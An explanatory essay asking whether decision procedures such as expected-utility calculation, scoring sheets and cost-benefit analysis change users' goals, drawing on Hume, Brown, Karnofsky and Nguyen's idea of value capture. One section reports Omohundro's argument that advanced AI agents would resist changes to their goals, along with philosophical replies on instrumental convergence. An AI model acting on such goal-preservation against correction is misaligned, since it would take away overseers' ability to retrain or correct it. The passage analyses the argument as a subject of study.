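# Whether adopting formal decision procedures changes the goals of the people who use them

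## What a formal decision procedure is, and what would count as changing a goal

A formal decision procedure is an explicit rule for turning stated aims and estimates into a choice. The user writes down what matters, assigns numbers to the options, combines them in a fixed way and takes the option with the best total. Governments use such procedures to choose between roads and hospitals, charities to choose between programmes, and individuals to choose between flats or jobs. The best known are expected-utility calculation, the weighted scoring sheet and cost-benefit analysis.

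People adopt formal decision procedures to get more of what they already want. Some writers hold that a procedure can only serve the goals its user brings to it. Others, including the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, think it can also change those goals. Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases in which a ready-made, usually simplified statement of a value comes to dominate someone's reasoning.

Everyday words like "prefer" blur distinctions that matter in this dispute. Someone who prefers the better-paid of two jobs may love money, may want what money buys, or may have heard that the other firm is about to close. Here, a goal is something a person wants for its own sake rather than as a means. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and it may rest on goals, beliefs or both. A choice change occurs when someone decides differently while using a procedure, and it may leave her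 goals unchanged. A goal change is a shift in what she wants for its own sake that lasts after she stops using the procedure.

### Three procedures

Expected utility is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The user lists the possible outcomes of each option and gives each outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the more she wants it. She multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose she can keep a secure job, worth 6 to her, or join a startup, worth 10 if it survives and 1 if it fails. If she thinks the startup has a 50% chance of surviving, joining has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so she keeps her job. If she thinks the chance is 60%, the total is 6.4, so she joins. She wants the same things in both cases and has changed only her estimate of the startup's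 chances.

To fill in a weighted scoring sheet, the user picks a few criteria, scores each option on each one, multiplies each score by a weight for that criterion's importance, and adds up the results for each option. The calculation doesn't include probabilities. The scores often rest on a proxy, a simpler and usually measurable quantity that stands in for what the user cares about. For example, salary may stand in for security.

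Cost-benefit analysis uses money instead of scores. British officials who follow the *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, estimate the main social costs and benefits of each option in pounds, discount those that fall in later years, and subtract costs from benefits. A flood wall that costs £10 million and prevents £14 million of damage, both after discounting, would have a net value of £4 million and a benefit-cost ratio of 1.4. Officials also have to consider risks, the distribution of gains and losses, and effects that nobody can price.

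The UK government says its guidance "does not set these objectives", which is the job of ministers. But it also expects officials to help decision makers form their objectives where necessary, and to state them in a specific and measurable form, so even in the official account method and aim are not fully separate. The guidance advises against simple "weighting and scoring" because the weights lack an objective basis, but accepts a more careful related method, multi-criteria decision analysis with swing weighting. In swing weighting, the user considers how much it would matter to move from the worst available level of a criterion to the best. This addresses a defect in simple weighting, where a weight of 0.6 on pay is meaningless until the user knows how much money a point of pay represents.

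### The rules behind expected utility

The expected-utility calculation above used assumed values of 10, 6 and 1. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from a person's preferences, if those preferences are consistent. They set out rules for how a person ranks lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with given probabilities.

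Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This seems unproblematic when the options are similar, such as two investment portfolios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a harder example, in which the options are that two more people in the world learn to read or that two more people reach the age of sixty. It is not obvious that a reasonable person must either prefer one of these or be indifferent between them.

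Transitivity requires that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence is the money pump argument. Suppose she breaks this rule by strictly preferring A to C. If she starts with A, she will agree to swap it for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. She ends up with A again and less money, although every swap fit her preferences.

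Independence requires that if she prefers one job to another, she also prefers a coin toss between the first job and her present post to a coin toss between the second job and her present post, because the two gambles differ only in what happens on heads. *VNM Theorem*, an entry on the rationality discussion site LessWrong, also includes continuity, a more technical condition, among the four axioms. Continuity requires that if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

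Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries obey all four rules, there is a utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred ones) whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who likes a holiday in Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 5, it would have a utility of 4. The zero and the unit are conventions, since any function a·u + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences as u. We therefore cannot tell from these numbers whether one person enjoys Bangkok more than another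 does.

The theorem starts with a person's preferences and derives numbers from them, without requiring her to calculate anything. If her preferences already obey the rules, her utility function describes them and gives her no reason to change any. If they break the rules, as people's preferences often do, she has to give up at least one preference before a utility function can represent them, and the theorem does not determine which. Some philosophers argue that giving up preferences in this way changes her goals.

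A utility function also summarises preferences without recording the reasons for them. Two applicants could assign matching utilities to every job on offer, one because she wants to be rich and the other because she has school fees to pay. So a change in the numbers does not prove that goals have changed.

### A choice between two jobs

Ellen has two offers. She scores them out of ten for pay and for family time and gives pay a weight of 0.6.

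| | Pay | Family time | Total, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Job B | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

With her weights, job A wins by 6.4 to 6.2, and with equal weights, job B wins by 6.5 to 6.0. The two jobs tie when the weight on pay is 4/7, or about 0.57. Few people know their preferences precisely enough to say whether pay counts for 57 or 60 per cent of a decision, yet that difference changes which job wins.

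The legal scholars Arlen and Kornhauser point out in *Does the Law Change Preferences?* (2021) that a weighted sum assumes the criteria are separable, and that only a small share of possible rankings have this property. For Ellen, separability means roughly that a point of family time must be worth the same whatever her pay. If a free evening is worth little to her when she can't cover her rent but a lot when she can, she has no fixed weights to write down, and the sheet can record only a simplified version of what she wants.

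Suppose now that the sheet makes a difference. It can do so in at least four ways.

She may learn a fact that changes her choice. While filling in the column for family time, she checks the contract for job A and finds that it includes weekend duty. She lowers A's score for family time from 4 to 2, which reduces its total to 5.6, and she takes B. Her preference between the jobs has reversed because her beliefs about A changed, but she still values pay and family time as she did before.

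She may correct the weights. Dismayed to see job A come out ahead, she concludes that 0.6 had always overstated how much pay matters to her, changes the weights to one half each, and takes job B. The change looks the same on paper whether she has corrected a description of her goals or changed the goals themselves. If her past conduct fits the new weights (say she has turned down overtime for years), she has improved the description. If it doesn't, her goals may have changed.

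Or she may leave the weights alone and take job A against her own feeling, perhaps because she trusts arithmetic more than her moods or wants a reason she can give her father. This is a choice change, because she chose differently than she would have unaided, and she may well regret it.

In the last case, Ellen takes job A and throws the sheet away. A year later her employer offers her a four-day week at lower pay, which she would once have accepted immediately, and she declines. Her family and finances have not changed, but she has come to care about a high salary for its own sake. This is the only one of the four cases that is clearly a goal change. If she never decided on it, it is also value drift, the gradual kind of goal change that a person does not choose. Even so, the sheet may not have caused the change. A year among well-paid colleagues could have had the same effect on someone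 who picked the job by tossing a coin. Evidence that the sheet was the cause would have to come from comparing people who took similar jobs with and without using one.

### Why altered behaviour proves little

Legal scholars have had a similar argument about statutes. When a new law deters more people than the threat of punishment can account for, some conclude that it has changed what people want. Others think it has changed the drawbacks people see in acting, beyond the legal penalty. Arlen and Kornhauser take the second view. In their account, a person judges her options by several criteria, such as taste, price and calories for a restaurant meal, and combines them into one overall ranking. A law changes her preferences only if it changes the criteria or the way she combines them. This definition of "preference" is stricter than the one above and close to what "goal" means here.

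Few changes in behaviour meet that standard. A diner who avoids eating highly sentient animals stops ordering octopus when she learns how intelligent octopuses are, but her criteria have not changed. A driver who used to pass a school at 30 miles an hour slows down when the city imposes a limit of 20. She may fear the fine, infer that the road is more dangerous than she had thought, or dread disapproving looks from other parents, none of which requires her to value anything new.

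In their bribery case, Hui cares about her career and about not harming others, while Janice cares only about her own career and comfort. Both could win a contract with a bribe and are sure nobody will catch them. A new law then convinces both that bribery does serious harm. Janice still pays the bribe, but Hui refrains. Both women acquired the same belief, but it changed only Hui's conduct because she already cared about not harming others.

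A long record of changed behaviour does not show that someone's goals have changed either. The legal scholar Robert Cooter argued that a reputation for integrity is so useful that self-interested people will change their values to earn it. Arlen and Kornhauser reply that this follows only if nobody can fake integrity. A person can obey every law whose breach her business partners might discover and behave as before where they will not look. Similarly, a grants officer whose employer introduces scoring sheets may start backing the highest-scoring applicant every time. Her record of decisions would be the same whether the scores had taught her something, she did not want to defend a low-scoring choice to her director, or she had come to care about the scores.

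According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. By contrast, in the theory of revealed preference, popular among economists, a preference is just a pattern of choice, so every changed choice counts as a changed preference. That definition leaves the question about goals unanswered, because it gives no way to distinguish a change in goals from a change in choices. The philosopher Hausman criticises attempts to define preferences by choices.

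The legal argument can be pushed too far, however. Some of its criteria, such as being a moral person or standing well with others, are so broad that almost any change in what a person wants can pass for a change of belief. On such a description, Ellen always wanted a good life and has only revised her opinion of what a good life contains. Arlen and Kornhauser acknowledge that the analyst chooses the criteria to suit the problem. For a choice of job, it makes sense to use criteria as specific as pay and family time, because Ellen would recognise those as things she cares about.

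They also limit their conclusion to the short run. They accept that injury and trauma can change preferences, and that a law that the state enforces for long enough can change the surroundings in which people grow up, and so what they come to value. A scoring sheet filled in on a single afternoon resembles the new speed limit, but a ranking that a profession lives with for twenty years is more like an upbringing, and their argument doesn't rule out that it could change goals.

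### Three tests

A decision alone is not enough evidence to distinguish a change in someone's goals from something that only looks like one. It helps to check whether the shift persists when the person stops using the procedure, whether it carries over to other choices, and whether the person endorses it on reflection.

Persistence is the simplest to check. The test is to remove the sheet, along with anyone who might inspect it, and see what the person chooses. If Ellen took job A out of deference to the arithmetic, she should go back to favouring family time once the sheet is gone. Janice's case shows why the audience has to be removed too. But persistence is not enough to show that a goal has changed, because facts and habits that people learned from a procedure also persist.

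Carry-over to other decisions helps with both. What Ellen learned about weekend duty at one firm applies only to that firm, whereas a stronger desire for money should also show in her holidays, her attitude to overtime and the advice she gives her children. General beliefs are harder to tell apart from goals because they can affect as many decisions. If she has become convinced that children do better in richer households, she will favour pay in many decisions, even though all she wants is still the good of her children. One test is to try to undo the belief. If she sees convincing evidence that it is false and loses interest in the higher salary, she wanted the salary as a means. If she stays interested, a goal change becomes the likelier explanation.

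Whether a person endorses a change in her goals doesn't establish whether the change took place, since she can have a goal she deplores. Her reflection can show whether she regards the shift as a correction, as something she has grown into, or as something that happened to her. A short text on value drift on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes both welcome and unwelcome drift. People may grow wiser and adopt more sensible positions, but they may also be dismayed by the idea of moving to the opposite end of the political spectrum and want to prevent it. The future self might be content with that move, so anyone who uses endorsement as a test has to specify whether the earlier or the later self is reflecting.

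## The view that a procedure only serves the goals it is given

Some people who build and teach formal decision procedures regard them as neutral. The user supplies her aims and estimates, the procedure works out which option fits them best, and any later change in her aims has some other cause. Rex Brown, who spent some fifty years helping executives, officials and private individuals make decisions, takes roughly this view in *Decision theory as an aid to private choice* (2012). He says that applied decision theory, the practical use of expected-utility calculation and related models, simply aligns a person's choices with her other judgements. If so, a scoring sheet could lead someone to take a different job, but it could not make her love money for its own sake.

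The case for neutrality draws on Hume's theory of motivation, the abstractness of the consistency rules, how careful users respond when a result feels wrong, and an argument that rational agents protect their goals.

### Hume on reason and desire

The Scottish philosopher David Hume divides reasoning into two kinds in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Demonstration deals with mathematics and other relations between ideas, and probability deals with causes and effects. He argues that neither alone can move anyone to act. In his example, a merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he had no use for the answer, the arithmetic would give him no reason to do anything.

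Hume gives a similar account of reasoning about causes. When someone expects pleasure or pain from an object, she wants to get it or avoid it, and this feeling extends to whatever she believes will cause it. Better reasoning about causes will therefore change what she does. But if she is indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that they are connected will not motivate her. Hume infers that reason cannot oppose a desire either, since only a contrary impulse could do that. This is the basis for his remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

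Hume also thinks that a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false. People can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when someone acting on it chooses means that won't work, and even then the mistake is in the judgement. He concludes that a man who would rather see the world end than get a scratch on his finger need not be making a mistake in reasoning.

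An expected-utility calculation consists of probabilities and arithmetic, the two kinds of reasoning Hume describes. If he is right, the calculation can show Ellen which job gives her more of what she wants, but it can't make her want something new for its own sake. Hume also says that a desire that depends on a belief ends when the belief does. He may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but he stops once someone convinces him that it isn't. If Ellen wants a higher salary only because she believes it will help her children, that desire should disappear with the belief.

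However, using a procedure involves more than reasoning. Someone who fills in scoring sheets every week for ten years also looks at the pay column every week, hears colleagues praise high scores, and gets used to setting aside whatever has no column. Any of these could change her desires without any argument. Hume's argument doesn't rule this out. He says the passion that prevails in a person depends on her character and present disposition, and years of calculating could plausibly affect both.

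Hume's account of "calm passions" creates another difficulty. Some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, cause so little agitation that people mistake them for reason. Suppose a donor starts calculating expected value and switches her giving from a local hospital to strangers abroad. A follower of Hume could say that she always felt a calm benevolence towards strangers and that the calculation only showed her how to act on it. This may be true, but he could say the same about almost any change in her giving. To support it, he would need evidence that she felt this benevolence before she began to calculate.

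### Rules that a saint and a miser can both obey

Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity restrict how a person's preferences fit together, but not what those preferences are about. Suppose a saint and a miser each have £1,000 and can make an investment with an even chance of returning £3,000 or nothing. The miser wants to keep as many pounds as possible and the saint wants to give away as many as possible. If each cares equally about every pound, both calculate an expected return of £1,500 and invest. If they win, the saint can give the £3,000 to a hospital and the miser can put it in the bank without either of them breaking a rule.

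Brown defends this neutrality even where the results are repugnant. One adolescent he worked with was deciding whether to become a drug dealer. The boy wanted to get rich fast and did not care whose lives he ruined, and an analysis of his stated values and beliefs indicated that he should become one. Brown adds that decision theory could logically support Hitler's decision to exterminate the Jews, if it reflected Hitler's values. Someone with decent values would get a decent recommendation from the same method. The organisational theorist James March argued at a conference in 1978 that decision theory could never lead a certain public figure to adopt a cynical, self-serving policy, because she was not that kind of person. Brown replies that a model of her decision would include her values, so the policy would not come out as her best choice.

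The result of the boy's analysis matched what he put into it, and a method with goals of its own would presumably have given him a different answer. But this is only one analysis, and Brown does not report what the boy chose or what he wanted a year later.

The theorem also describes someone whose preferences already obey the rules, whereas people often adopt the method because theirs do not. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could drive in circles for ever without getting anywhere she likes better. To become consistent she has to give up one of the three preferences, and her choice matters a great deal:

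| Preference she gives up | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| Memphis over New York | New York, Chicago, Memphis |
| New York over Chicago | Chicago, Memphis, New York |
| Chicago over Memphis | Memphis, New York, Chicago |

Each repair puts a different city first, and the rules allow all three. Brown accepts that decision theory can detect such incoherence but cannot directly resolve it, and that any one person could adopt many coherent sets of judgements. He suggests she should look for the set that best fits everything in her mind, perhaps by keeping the judgements she holds most firmly, though he admits "best fit" is a problematic concept. If she liked Chicago better than Memphis only because she had misread the rents, she can drop that preference and keep all her goals. If she holds all three preferences equally firmly and none rests on a mistake, Brown's suggestion gives her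 no way to choose which to drop.

A defender of neutrality can also point out that people don't have to fix every inconsistency. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses the pros and cons of deciding by probabilities and values in his essay *Bayesian Mindset*. He thinks real people probably don't even act as if they were maximising expected utility, and that this isn't necessarily a serious problem, because people can make many mistakes and still do well. A user who agrees can consult the calculation and leave her harmless inconsistencies alone. She keeps her goals unchanged, but she no longer has the theorem's guarantee that one utility function represents them.

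### Treating a clash as a missing input

In 1961 Brown advised the European vice-president of Stanley Tools on where to put a new regional headquarters. His model covered only the economic criteria that the vice-president had specified, and it favoured southern Germany. The vice-president chose Geneva because it had an international school for his children. Brown concluded that he had missed a decisive criterion, if his job was to serve the man rather than the company. The model was incomplete, but the vice-president's goals were the same before and after the analysis.

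Julia Galef describes a similar habit in *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality*, an essay about the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning techniques. In Goal Factoring, one of its standard classes, students list what they get out of an activity and look for easier ways to get it. Someone who does martial arts for exercise and self-defence might decide to jog to work and carry a defensive spray instead. If the thought of stopping still makes her sad, she probably has other reasons for going. Perhaps she thinks martial arts are cool. Galef says that this reason should count in the decision too.

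Brown recommends making a judgement in several ways, including by intuition, and reconciling the answers. This gives feelings a regular role in the procedure, so a user can correct her inputs before a poor model has much chance to affect her goals. But this works only if she still notices when the answers conflict, and some of Brown's own stories show how easily people miss such conflicts.

He was once late for a class and considered driving illegally in a carpool lane. He calculated that avoiding a 50% risk of being late was worth a 5% chance of a $50 fine, and took the lane. He realised too late that being stopped by the police would almost certainly make him late, and that he had not considered his distaste for breaking the law. He thinks he would have taken both into account if the calculation hadn't distracted him. His distaste survived and he regretted the choice, which supports the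 view that the procedure is neutral about goals, but the case also counts against relying on such a feeling to come in time to affect the decision.

A clash is also easier to notice when the answer is absurd. Brown imagines O.J. Simpson, the sports star whom a jury acquitted of two murders in 1995, defending the killings by cost-benefit analysis. In this defense, the two deaths cost society $40 million, at $20 million per life, while the trial gave 100 million viewers $10 worth of entertainment each, a benefit of $1 billion. The conclusion is obviously monstrous, so people look for the error. Brown warns that many would not spot such an error right away if the conclusion were less ridiculous.

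Some users may also notice a feeling and dismiss it. Explicit values appeal to Karnofsky partly because he could choose ones he can stand behind, such as helping people, and exclude others, such as feeling good about himself. The parts of him with "bad" values would then have to quiet down or start giving insincere probabilities, which he could catch by checking their accuracy over time. Galef's student might treat a pang of sadness as a missing input, while Karnofsky's ideal decision maker might treat the same pang as a bad value, and they can't use the calculation to decide which it is. Galef says that aspiring rationalists sometimes forget to listen for such feelings. Experiments on whether people correct their choices after someone points out an inconsistency do not show how often they would notice an inconsistency on their own.

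### What a model can and cannot hold

Applied decision theory is well suited to choices like the one Brown faced at 55, when he had to decide whether to replace an arthritic hip immediately or wait about ten years. In an illustrative version of the calculation, he put the chance of needing a second operation at 40% and assigned utilities of 50 to surgery followed by a second operation, 90 to surgery without one and 60 to waiting. Immediate surgery then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74, which is higher than the 60 for waiting. Models can also represent judgements based on several criteria, on comparison with past cases or on other people's advice, and they can include emotions that reflect what a person really values.

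However, a model addresses only a few of the many questions that might bring something relevant to mind. People often misjudge how happy they will be in a future situation, so even the values they write down may be wrong. Models also handle gradual commitment badly. A couple get to know each other step by step and can back off at any point, whereas a manageable model usually treats marriage as a single choice. Brown concludes that, with some significant exceptions, models have rarely brought people closer to their ideal choice than unaided judgement has.

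These faults affect how well a procedure serves a person's goals, but a procedure can serve goals badly without changing them. Brown also says that his analyses seem to have changed few decisions and mostly provided reassurance and justification. In one case, a simple model supported an anti-crime bill before the US Senate Judiciary Committee, but an influential association of police chiefs, whose political support the chairman needed, opposed the bill. Brown's team added a criterion called "electoral security" and let the chairman fill in his own numbers privately. The bill failed. If most analyses influence choices so little, they are unlikely to influence goals much. But Brown describes his essay as personal thoughts, not tested findings. A client who sees one model is also in a different position from an employee whose work depends on the same score every month.

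Karnofsky is more enthusiastic. He recommends connecting opinions to specific predictions, then assigning probabilities to the predictions and values to the outcomes. For example, if there is a 1% chance that he will claim a $500 refund, travel insurance is worth $5 to him, so he should not pay $10 for it. For harder questions, he hopes that the method can separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Two politicians arguing over a spending bill might disagree about whether it will reduce future wages, or about how much future wages matter compared with helping people now, and their speeches often leave this unclear. He also thinks that numbers help people notice the difference between helping 10,000 people and helping 12,000.

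Karnofsky worries that the method can give too much weight to considerations that are easy to put into words, and too little to intuition and tradition. For example, someone may sense that an organisation in which one person has two bosses will go wrong, but be unable to predict how. People also assign a 1% or 10% chance to unlikely events out of modesty, and if the stakes are high enough, those made-up probabilities can dominate a decision. He considers the valuing step the least practical part, and says the whole approach has little evidence or track record to support it.

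Karnofsky reports that calculations made him sympathetic to directing philanthropy towards animals and the long-term future, though not fully convinced. A defender of neutrality would say that he already wanted to do good and learned that these causes could do more good than he had guessed. His account partly supports this, since he describes calculations in which one factor turned out to be surprisingly large. But he also spent a lot of time reading philosophy and questioning his own values, so both his beliefs and his goals may have changed.

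### Omohundro's argument for protecting goals

According to the arguments so far, a procedure cannot change its user's goals, or a careful user can correct it. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) gives a reason to expect active resistance to changes in goals. The paper is about advanced AI systems, but its reasoning applies to anything that chooses actions by their expected effect on its goals.

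Such an agent can evaluate a change to its goals like any other action, by predicting the consequences. After the change, it would pursue the new goals in everything it did. That future usually looks bad by its present goals, so it refuses. Omohundro gives the example of an arsonist who tries to persuade a book-loving agent to burn books. If the agent gave in, it would work against everything it now cares about. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and let others know about it to deter them from harming it.

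A person can reason in this way too. Suppose Ellen foresees that a year working with the well-paid staff at job A would make her care less about her evenings. Given her present goals, that is a drawback of the job. If she takes one point off A's score for family time to reflect this, A's total falls from 6.4 to 6.0, below B's 6.2. She then takes B, and the scoring sheet has helped her protect her goals.

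This works only for changes that Ellen foresees. If she doesn't expect the job to change her, she won't enter that change on the sheet. Omohundro expects his systems to study themselves in detail before altering anything, because even a subtle change of goals could do lasting damage. People have much less insight into themselves, and their values can drift without their noticing. Omohundro also wants the agent to have an explicit statement of its goals to protect. But people find it hard to write down everything they care about, so a person who guards her written statement may be protecting an incomplete version of her goals.

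Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent who gives up a goal does not thereby fail to pursue any goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second, so she never neglects a goal she has at the time. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue at that moment and keeping the goal is a necessary means to it.

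Another participant in that discussion traces the dispute to how an agent values the future. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of the world at later times. An agent might value them all by its present standard, V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …, which gives it a reason to protect its goals. Or it might value each by the standard it will have by then, V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …, in which case it would do best to acquire goals that are very easy to satisfy. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them content by making them stop caring about their children, which suggests that people use something like the first formula for the goals that matter most to them. But that is a fact about those people, and Omohundro's argument needs the extra premise that an agent values the future in this way.

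In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask how widely Omohundro's argument applies. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), which draws on his work, he finds that an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards preserving them but not certain to do so. Omohundro's argument likewise supports the claim that people tend to resist goal changes they can foresee, which is weaker than the claim that procedures do not change people's goals.

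### What the view predicts

Suppose Ellen has used scoring sheets for years. If they only serve her goals, then when she stops using them and nobody is checking, she will choose as she would have before she started, except where she has learned something. She may remember to ask about weekend duty, and she may keep the equal weights if they describe her better than the old ones did. But she will not have come to want a high salary for its own sake.

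What she learned should carry over only to decisions it bears on. If a general belief has made her care more about pay, that extra concern should disappear once she learns the belief is false, as Hume's longing for the fruit does.

If the view is right, the earlier Ellen would also endorse what the later Ellen wants, given the same facts. The later Ellen may still regret some decisions, but by standards she already had, as when Brown regretted taking the traffic lane. The view would be hard to defend if the earlier Ellen, knowing everything the later Ellen knows, still objected to the new goals.

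Even then, critics of neutrality would need a comparison with people who did similar work without scoring sheets, since the job alone could have changed Ellen. Defenders would have to state her goals before she starts. Otherwise they could credit her afterwards with a calm love of money that nobody had noticed, and no result could count against their view.

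## The view that a simplified goal replaces the real one

The case that formal procedures leave goals unchanged is weakest for people who work with the same score for years, because attention, habit and praise can change what people want even when their reasoning is sound. Nguyen (2024) describes in *Value Capture* how this could happen. Someone starts with a goal that is hard to put into words, finds a simpler, numerical version of it, and ends up pursuing the number.

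In Nguyen's first example, a relative of his toured Europe with two friends, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits to count their steps. John and Shelley refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps were more important than art or friendship; walking was just the only one of the three they had a number for.

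The story fits other explanations. John and Shelley may always have cared more about fitness than about opera, or they may have wanted a polite excuse. It would be stronger evidence if they still skipped dinner for a walk after a month without the devices.

### The three conditions

Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, requires three things:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
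2. They are in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit statement of some value, usually simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
3. That statement, in unmodified form, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

Value capture, as Nguyen uses the term, can happen whether or not people willingly adopt the simplified statement of their values. It does not include cases where someone takes a value from her family or religion and then adapts it to her own life.

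Groups can meet the conditions too. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to Nguyen, the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that the committee behind the index published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Readers largely ignored the report, and governments worked hard to improve their rank although no concrete reward depended on it. This is better evidence than the holiday example because it rules out material incentives, but a government might still want a high rank only to impress voters.

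A metric can replace values that a person already holds, or she can adopt it instead of forming her own. In the second case she has no earlier goal to compare with the new one, so asking whether she would go back to her old choices does not help. The useful comparison is with similar people who never saw the metric.

### Capture and controlled use

In wholesale capture, a person changes how she describes her values. For example, she may have chosen a career for joy but now care only about the money. In application capture, she still describes her values the same way but judges success by a metric. An academic may say all her life that she values truth and understanding, yet judge her articles by their citations and the rank of the journal, and write more articles like the ones that did well on those measures. Nguyen suspects that application capture is just as common as wholesale capture.

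He does not count the controlled use of a proxy. Someone who feels clumsy after too many hours at a laptop may want to move comfortably again. That is a hard thing to aim at on a busy day, so she aims at a number of steps. After a few months she asks whether she is happier and whether her body works better, and she keeps, changes or drops the target accordingly. The three cases look like this for someone who walks:

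| | What she says she wants | How she judges success | What she does if her knees hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale capture | More steps | By the step count | Keeps walking |
| Application capture | Better health | By the step count | Keeps walking |
| Controlled use | Better health | By how she feels and moves | Changes the target |

Wholesale capture is a goal change in the sense used here, but application capture is harder to classify. If the academic retires, stops checking her citations, and goes back to judging papers by what she learns from them, then she had the same goals throughout and applied them badly. If she can no longer tell a good paper from a well-cited one and doesn't mind, her goal has effectively changed. She would describe her values the same way in both cases, so a survey of people's values would not detect the difference.

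People can also easily go from using a simplified goal in a controlled way to letting it replace the real one. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit to become healthier or happier and found years later that they had forgotten that larger goal.

### Why people come to decide by the score

Nguyen's explanation starts with how hard it is to apply rich values. Someone who wants to be healthy in a broad sense has to work out whether tonight she needs a run, a long dinner with friends or an early night. A step count spares her this work, because she can see at a glance whether she has reached 10,000.

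People also tend to trust numbers just because they are numbers. Nguyen suggests that this comes partly from cognitive fluency, the ease with which someone processes information. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to accept a claim when it is familiar or printed in a legible font. Almost everyone is familiar with numbers, so numbers may get the same unearned trust. This step is conjecture, since findings about fonts and familiarity don't show that people adopt goals in this way. Experiments that present choices in numbers test the effect on decisions more directly.

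A score is also easier to justify to others. Institutions standardise their metrics so that people with little shared background can understand them, whereas a love of an odd old comedy may take a long time to explain. Nguyen has seen this effect in meetings, where a group may agree that it cares most about a loosely defined value such as fostering curiosity, but still make its daily decisions by whatever clear metrics are available.

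Trust and easy justification explain why people would decide by a score, but an official could use scores in every report without caring about them. Nguyen therefore needs another reason why people internalise scores, and he finds it in games. A player takes on an artificial goal and knows exactly what she is trying to do and how well she is doing it. Someone who adopts a metric as her goal is relieved of doubt at work in the same way, and if her colleagues adopt it too, they no longer have to explain their values to one another.

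### Law schools and their applicants

Nguyen's main evidence is *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school rankings in *US News & World Report*. As Nguyen reports their account, there were no such rankings before the magazine began to publish them. Some schools concentrated on academic research, some on corporate law, and others on serving their local community. Applicants read about these different missions, visited schools, talked to people, and often had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal career.

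The ranking formula gives most weight to the grades and admission test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that focused on poorly served local communities therefore dropped in the ranking, and its donations and applications quickly fell. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools have since given up their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula.

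Nguyen accepts that incentives could explain what the schools did. Even a dean who still believed in the old mission would have had to protect the school's rank or see its income fall. The schools' conduct is therefore evidence that their choices changed, but they would have acted the same way if no dean's goals had changed.

Nguyen thinks the applicants are different. Some of them cared about rank because employers do, and he would not call that capture. An applicant who wants to work for immigration reform may need the influence that a highly ranked school brings, and she can weigh rank against a school's training in activism. But Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions between prospective students and concluded that most of them seemed to care about the rankings directly. They assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school and that the ranking determined which school was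 best.

This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't settle what the applicants wanted for its own sake. People who discuss admissions online may care more about rank than other applicants do. An applicant who believes that a higher rank always leads to a better career will also talk as if only rank mattered, but she would lose interest in it if she learned that employers in her field ignored it. The study better supports a more modest claim, that the rankings displaced a process in which applicants used to work out their goals. That would affect even applicants who never came to value rank for its own sake.

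### What Nguyen thinks people lose

Nguyen names three possible harms. People may lose detailed control over their own values, and that control may be good in itself. Very explicit values may leave out some of what people care about. Standardised values may also fit particular people badly. Nguyen is least sure about the loss of control. He based an early draft on it but abandoned that version after reading feminist critics of idealised pictures of autonomy. The published argument concentrates on poor fit.

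This view relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people improve their goals. They try one out, and treat interest and enjoyment as signs that it suits them and boredom as a sign that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of climbing ever harder routes on a shared difficulty scale, and he was miserable. He switched to looking for elegant routes and climbing them with as much control as he could, and came home happy. Other climbers flourish under the difficulty scale, but someone who takes it as given has no way to find out whether it suits her.

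Pursuing a simplified goal can also make the activity itself less valuable. Nguyen argues that people who use Twitter to pursue likes get less of the understanding and connection that make conversation worthwhile.

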